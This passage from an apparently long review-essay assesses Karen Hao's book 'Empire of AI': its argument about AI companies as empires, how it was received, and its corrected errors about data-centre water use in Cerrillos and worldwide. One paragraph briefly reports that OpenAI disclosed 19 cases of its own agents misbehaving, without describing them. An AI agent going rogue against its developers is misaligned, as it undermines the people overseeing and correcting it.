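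Te Hiku got around this by asking people to read prepared sentences aloud, which even beginners could do. It offered a $5,000 prize to the community group that sent in the most recordings. In ten days, roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used these to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the result was 86% accurate. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives a figure of 92% for a later version.

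Hao particularly admires Te Hiku for asking the community whether it wanted the tool before building it. People who gave recordings still owned them. Te Hiku also wrote a licence that lets outsiders use the data only if they respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. In 2022, however, no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it.

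Te Hiku's project shows that consent and good results can go together, but it is a weaker example for the rest of the industry. Te reo's alphabet and sounds are similar enough to those of English for existing tools to work, and the Māori are a fairly large community. The later version used a toolkit from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and Te Hiku's leaders expected to need big technology companies to get te reo onto people's phones. Hao's other main example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, came from Google's DeepMind, which was itself pursuing AGI. So a specialised model need not be local or independent of the companies she calls empires. Hao has since put more emphasis on local development, telling Mahale in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction* (August 2026) that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local".

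Moving from chatbots to specialised models also fits awkwardly with Hao's labour reporting. The data-labelling boom that drew in so many Venezuelans came largely from carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW, which wanted self-driving cars. Self-driving cars are specialised systems that need very carefully labelled data. The move would therefore do little for someone like Fuentes unless her pay and conditions changed too.

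Hao does propose such changes. Khurana's *The New Colonialism* summarises them as redistributing knowledge, resources and influence through public funding for independent research, openness about training data, stronger labour protections and public education about AI. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls her roadmap "a little rudimentary" but a good start. Dessewffy is more doubtful, arguing that if the companies are as powerful as Hao says, it is hard to see who would make them give up any of that power, and that independent researchers will stay marginal as long as they cannot compete with the companies' scale.

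### How far does the analogy go?

Hao calls "empire" a metaphor but sometimes talks as if it were a literal description. She told Bianet that AI companies "literally grab a lot of land". *How Do We Escape Today's AI?* (ISRF, 2025), a sympathetic review, cites the phrase "race for total domination" in the British subtitle as a sign that she means "empire" literally.

Parts of the comparison are literal. Companies used people's work without asking, they rely on very cheap labour, and OpenAI says it is acting for all of humanity. The comparison is figurative mostly in how the companies get what they want. They generally buy or lease their land, and an author whose novel they copy still has the novel. Hao writes that annotators in Colombia and Kenya worked in conditions that "resembled indentured servitude", but no contract bound Fuentes to Appen, and she stayed because she had no better option.

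Hao concedes that AI companies do not engage in the "overt violence and brutality" of colonial rule. This is a bigger concession than she suggests, because empires used violence to take land and force people to work it. Her main historical parallel is the British East India Company. She told Hendrix that the company gained economic leverage in India, then political leverage, and eventually ruled it with the backing of the British crown. She left out that the company had its own army, which won it much of that territory. Dessewffy finds the parallel sketchy and asks whether Hao is really describing "familiar logics of digital capitalism" in more dramatic language.

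Hao's best argument for calling AI companies empires is probably about consent. She told Democracy Now! that every community she spoke to, from artists to water activists in Chile, had at first felt "a complete loss of agency" over its own future. Even without violence, people can be subject to decisions they had no part in, and "empire" is a reasonable, if loaded, word for that.

A harder problem is that much of Hao's argument would fit other industries. Position Papers' *Asking important questions about AI* argues that she is too harsh, because every industry has some impact and a book about electric cars or wind turbines could include similar material. Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess* reads the events at OpenAI as "a corporate tech story as old as time". Hao told Bianet that AI companies outsource their dirtiest work much as other industries do, but that people who buy clothes know somebody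 made them, while chatbot users may not realise there were any workers. Dessewffy adds that the inequalities Hao describes are older than AI, though the companies exploit them and sometimes make them worse.

These critics are largely right about resources and labour. A mining company also wants land, water and cheap workers, but it rarely employs so many of the scientists who might assess its product, or says that it alone can be trusted with the future of humanity. The comparison with empire is therefore most useful when Hao writes about knowledge and mission. Even so, the companies' control over knowledge is incomplete. By Hao's own account, DeepSeek's engineers built their model from techniques already in the published literature.

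### Her doubts beside the record of 2026

When Hao finished the book, she could point to several signs that generative AI might not pay off. In one 2024 survey of 2,500 people, 96% of top executives expected it to raise productivity, while 77% of the employees who used it said it had added to their workload. In June 2025 she called its economic impact "middling", which still looks defensible. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" and estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%.

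Her doubts about AGI have held up much worse. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026). People can still dispute whether such a system counts as AGI, but those who expect AGI soon now have much more than faith to go on. The doomers also have more evidence. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). Those cases are far less serious than human extinction, but the problem of controlling AI is now hard to call "completely theoretical".

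## How was the book received, and what did it get wrong?

Most reviewers admired Hao's reporting, including some who disliked her argument. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, reviewed the book alongside Hagey's *The Optimist* in The New York Times. Penguin Random House quotes him as calling Hao's book "excellent and deeply reported", but publishers choose favorable excerpts, so the quotation doesn't show whether he had reservations. Reformed Journal also found the book "deeply reported", and Kirkus Reviews called it "well-reported". In The Nation, Deck described Hao's picture of OpenAI as "forensic and comprehensive", and thought her claims about empire were strongest where she tied them to particular people and places.

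Critics complained mostly about balance and tone. The New Yorker called the book "admirably detailed" but also "one long pointed finger". Transformer's *Book Review*, which also covered Hagey's book, praised Hao's reporting as "exemplary" but said polemics and a lack of focus often undermined it. For example, Hao dismisses the whole idea of AGI because intelligence has no clean definition. The reviewer replied that most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, depend on what a system can do.

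The reviewer also found Hao's economics one-sided. She cites Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* for the view that technological revolutions tend to make life worse for people without power. The reviewer pointed to long-run improvements in life expectancy and child mortality across all of society. Both could be true, since new technology can impoverish one generation of workers and still leave their descendants better off.

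Transformer's reviewer preferred Hagey's *The Optimist* overall but found *Empire of AI* more damning. The reviewer thought Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially about the exit agreements that threatened departing employees' equity. Her access to Altman may partly explain this.

The National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave *Empire of AI* its 2025 nonfiction award on 26 March 2026. Christoph Irmscher, who chaired the committee, called it "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones", and praised Hao for showing how OpenAI's quest for dominance relied on exploited workers. Kirkus Reviews' *Winners of the LA Times Book Prizes Are Revealed* reports that the book also won the Los Angeles Times prize for science and technology.

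Hao's website also lists the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism, which the library gives to working journalists for nonfiction about current events. An 11-person committee read over 100 books to choose the finalists, according to Texas State Library's *2026 NYPL’s Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism Finalists* (2026). All three juries announced their winners after Hao had publicly corrected the book's best-known error.

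### The data centre in Cerrillos

The error is in chapter 12, "Plundered Earth", on the environmental impact of AI. In 2019 Google sought approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago with about 88,000 residents. MOSACAT, a group of local water activists, read the 347-page filing and found that the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this could be "more than one thousand times" what the entire population consumed in a year.

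Andy Masley challenged the comparison in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (November 2025). Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and says he is not an expert on water. He correctly suspected that Hao had mistaken a figure in cubic metres for one in litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the error made the residents' water use appear 1,000 times too small.

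A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so 169 litres a second comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. That number was the same before and after the correction:

| | As first printed | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre, litres a year | 5,329,584,000 | 5,329,584,000 |
| Residents of Cerrillos, litres in 2019 | 5,097,946 | 5,097,946,720 |
| Data centre divided by residents | 1,045 | 1.045 |
| Litres per resident per day | 0.16 | 159 |

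The check in the last row would have caught the mistake, because nobody can live on 0.16 litres of water a day. Masley pointed out that even during Cape Town's 2018 water emergency, the authorities allowed each person 50 litres a day. The corrected figure is close to the Chilean average of 170 to 180 litres.

Another clue was in the same chapter, where Hao writes that a similar data centre Google proposed in Uruguay would have used as much water as 55,000 people. One of Masley's readers thought it odd that the Chilean one would use as much as 88 million people.

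In the comments under Masley's post, he and Hao discussed the source of the error, a reply to a freedom of information request. In that reply, the municipal water agency, SMAPA, gave residential use in Cerrillos as 5,097,946.72. Hao said the numbers had seemed strange to her, so she had her Chilean collaborator ask SMAPA whether it meant cubic metres. SMAPA never answered. She and her collaborator then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, who corroborated the numbers, and Hao printed them.

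This error is worse than a simple slip because Hao had suspected the right explanation before publication. It also shows the limits of corroboration, since several people vouched for a figure that a single division calculation would have ruled out. They may all have got it from the same source.

In that first reply Hao did not concede the error but promised that her collaborator would visit SMAPA's offices if necessary. A month later, on 17 December, Hao (2025) announced the correction, thanked Masley and took "full responsibility". She explained that the government document said "litros de agua" (litres of water) where it should have said cubic metres.

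Masley had said that the figures had no units. Both descriptions may be accurate, because SMAPA copied the original request, which asked for "total liters of water", into its reply. The word "liters" could therefore have come from the request rather than the table.

Some later accounts misdescribe the mistake. The introduction to *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, says a bestselling book overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times". In the sentence at issue, Hao was writing about a single proposed building. She reported Google's figure correctly but understated the residents' water use.

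### How much would it have used?

In the new sentence, Hao writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". The comparison still uses 169 litres a second, the most that Google's permit would have allowed. In his November post, Masley had objected to treating that maximum as normal use. He argues that companies ask for enough to cover the hottest days with every server running, and normally use far less. His main evidence is Google's site at The Dalles in Oregon, which had the same maximum but used 275 million gallons in a year, about a fifth of what that maximum would allow.

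On that basis he estimates that the Cerrillos data centre would have used about 0.22 times as much water as the city. His arithmetic is a little loose. A fifth of the maximum would be 0.21 times the residents' use, but elsewhere he rounds up to a million gallons a day, which would give 0.27. He also converts a million gallons a day into 1.767 billion litres a year, when it should be about 1.39 billion. The unit error is certain, but his claim that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500 also depends on this discount, which rests mainly on one site in another country.

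Hao keeps the maximum because she thinks any particular discount would be speculation. Google never built the data centre, and researchers don't agree on what discount to apply. She also notes that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon asked the regional government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the authorised water consumption of its three existing data centres by 48%, citing climate change.

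The Spanish case is a useful answer to Masley's claim that no data centre regularly uses its full allowance. Amazon would have had little reason to ask for so much more if it expected to keep using only a fifth of its allowance. But neither reason explains why the new sentence doesn't tell readers that the figure is a maximum. "Could use" is accurate, but a few more words would have made that clear.

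The choice of comparison matters as much as the discount. SMAPA's network serves around 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighbouring areas, as well as businesses, and supplied about 54 billion litres in 2019. The data centre would have taken almost 10% of that at its maximum, and a little under 3% at a million gallons a day. These percentages are probably a better guide to the risk of a shortage than a comparison with the homes in one municipality, though a drinking-water system in a long drought might struggle to supply even 3%.

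In a WIRED article republished by Undark, Molly Taft reports that Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, so the facility's actual water use can't be measured. Taft accepts that Hao's number was badly wrong, but argues that a single facility asking for more water than all of a city's residents use is "still nothing to sneeze at".

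### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns AI's water use worldwide. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their figure, 4.2 billion to 6.6 billion cubic metres, was for water withdrawal, meaning all the water taken from a source. Consumption is only the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates. Masley points out that the researchers estimated consumption in the next sentence, at 0.38 billion to 0.60 billion cubic metres, or 100 billion to 158 billion gallons.

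So Hao had overstated consumption about elevenfold. Most of the difference is water that power stations take in while generating electricity for data centres and then return. Her paragraph also suggested that all of this water was drinking water, because the previous sentences stressed that cooling servers often takes "potable—yes, potable—water". Masley calculates from the same study that only about 3% would be drinking water.

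In the new version, Hao writes that AI "could use" that much "predominantly fresh water" and explains that the total includes water for generating electricity as well as cooling servers. She also changed the comparison with Britain from half of what the country consumes to half of what it withdraws. The paragraph is now accurate, but it would be more useful with the consumption figure, because few readers will guess from "use" that about nine-tenths of the water goes back.

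Researchers disagree about whether to count the water used by power stations. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a study of data centres' water use for the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Taft he was increasingly convinced that this off-site water should be left out, because it isn't usually counted for other industries. Leaving it out would remove most of the trillion-gallon figure.

### Masley's other objections

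In her November reply, Hao said that most of Masley's criticisms came down to "philosophical differences" and that she had set out her own philosophy in the book. But his criticism about withdrawal and consumption was factual, as her correction a month later showed. Her description better fits some of his other complaints, which are about context, and she did not address those individually.

Masley's criticism of the book's account of Arizona is well supported. Hao describes the state's severe water shortage at length but doesn't say how much of the water goes to data centres. Masley puts their use in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, at 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12% of the county's total. Golf courses use 29 billion gallons a year. These figures would probably give readers a quite different view of the problem.

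Masley's objection about Iowa is weaker. Hao reports that Microsoft's data centres used 11.5 million gallons, or 6% of the district's water, in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Masley compares this with the water needed for 14 acres of corn. But Iowa's corn grows mostly on rain, while the data centres drew on a local supply during a drought, so Hao's percentage is a better measure of the local burden.

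Masley is partly right about Uruguay. Hao blames the state for the fact that more than 80% of the country's fresh water goes to industry, mainly farming, instead of human consumption. Masley replies that the split is much the same in almost every country. He also says she gives no clear numbers for the data centre that Google proposed there, but the passage he quotes includes both a figure of two million gallons a day and the equivalent of 55,000 people's use. He estimates that the data centre would have used about 0.3% of the municipal supply, again assuming that Google would draw a fifth of its maximum. At the maximum, it would have used about 1.5%.

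After Hao made corrections, Masley added a note to the top of his post. He still disagreed with parts of her presentation, but he praised her for engaging with him and thought the chapter now gave readers a better understanding of how AI uses water.

### How much of the chapter depends on the error?

Most of the chapter's factual reporting does not rely on the Cerrillos comparison. MOSACAT objected to the 169 litres a second, which Hao reported correctly, and a request for that much drinking water during a megadrought was a good reason to object. Her account of the struggle in Uruguay, where Pena had to sue the government to see Google's water figures, doesn't depend on the comparison either, and neither does her complaint that companies make these plans without the consent of the people who live nearby.

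The error matters much more to the reader's sense of scale. A Google building that used as much water as 88 million people would be a catastrophe anywhere, whereas one that might use as much as 88,000 people, and probably less, is the subject of an ordinary planning dispute about a large industrial customer. Hao had also repeated the inflated figure in an interview with Tech Policy Press, so it reached people who hadn't read the book. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, whose author respects Hao, calls this perhaps the highest-profile debunked case in the debate over AI and water.

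With both corrections made, the chapter is fairly good evidence that some data centres can strain local water supplies, but poor evidence that AI is a major drain on the world's water. Cerrillos was not an ideal example of AI's water use, since Google proposed the data centre there three years before ChatGPT came out. The experts Taft interviewed took a similar view. Fengqi You, a professor of energy systems engineering at Cornell, said there was no nationwide crisis in the United States in the near term, but that in places already short of water, AI data centres are "gonna be a big problem".
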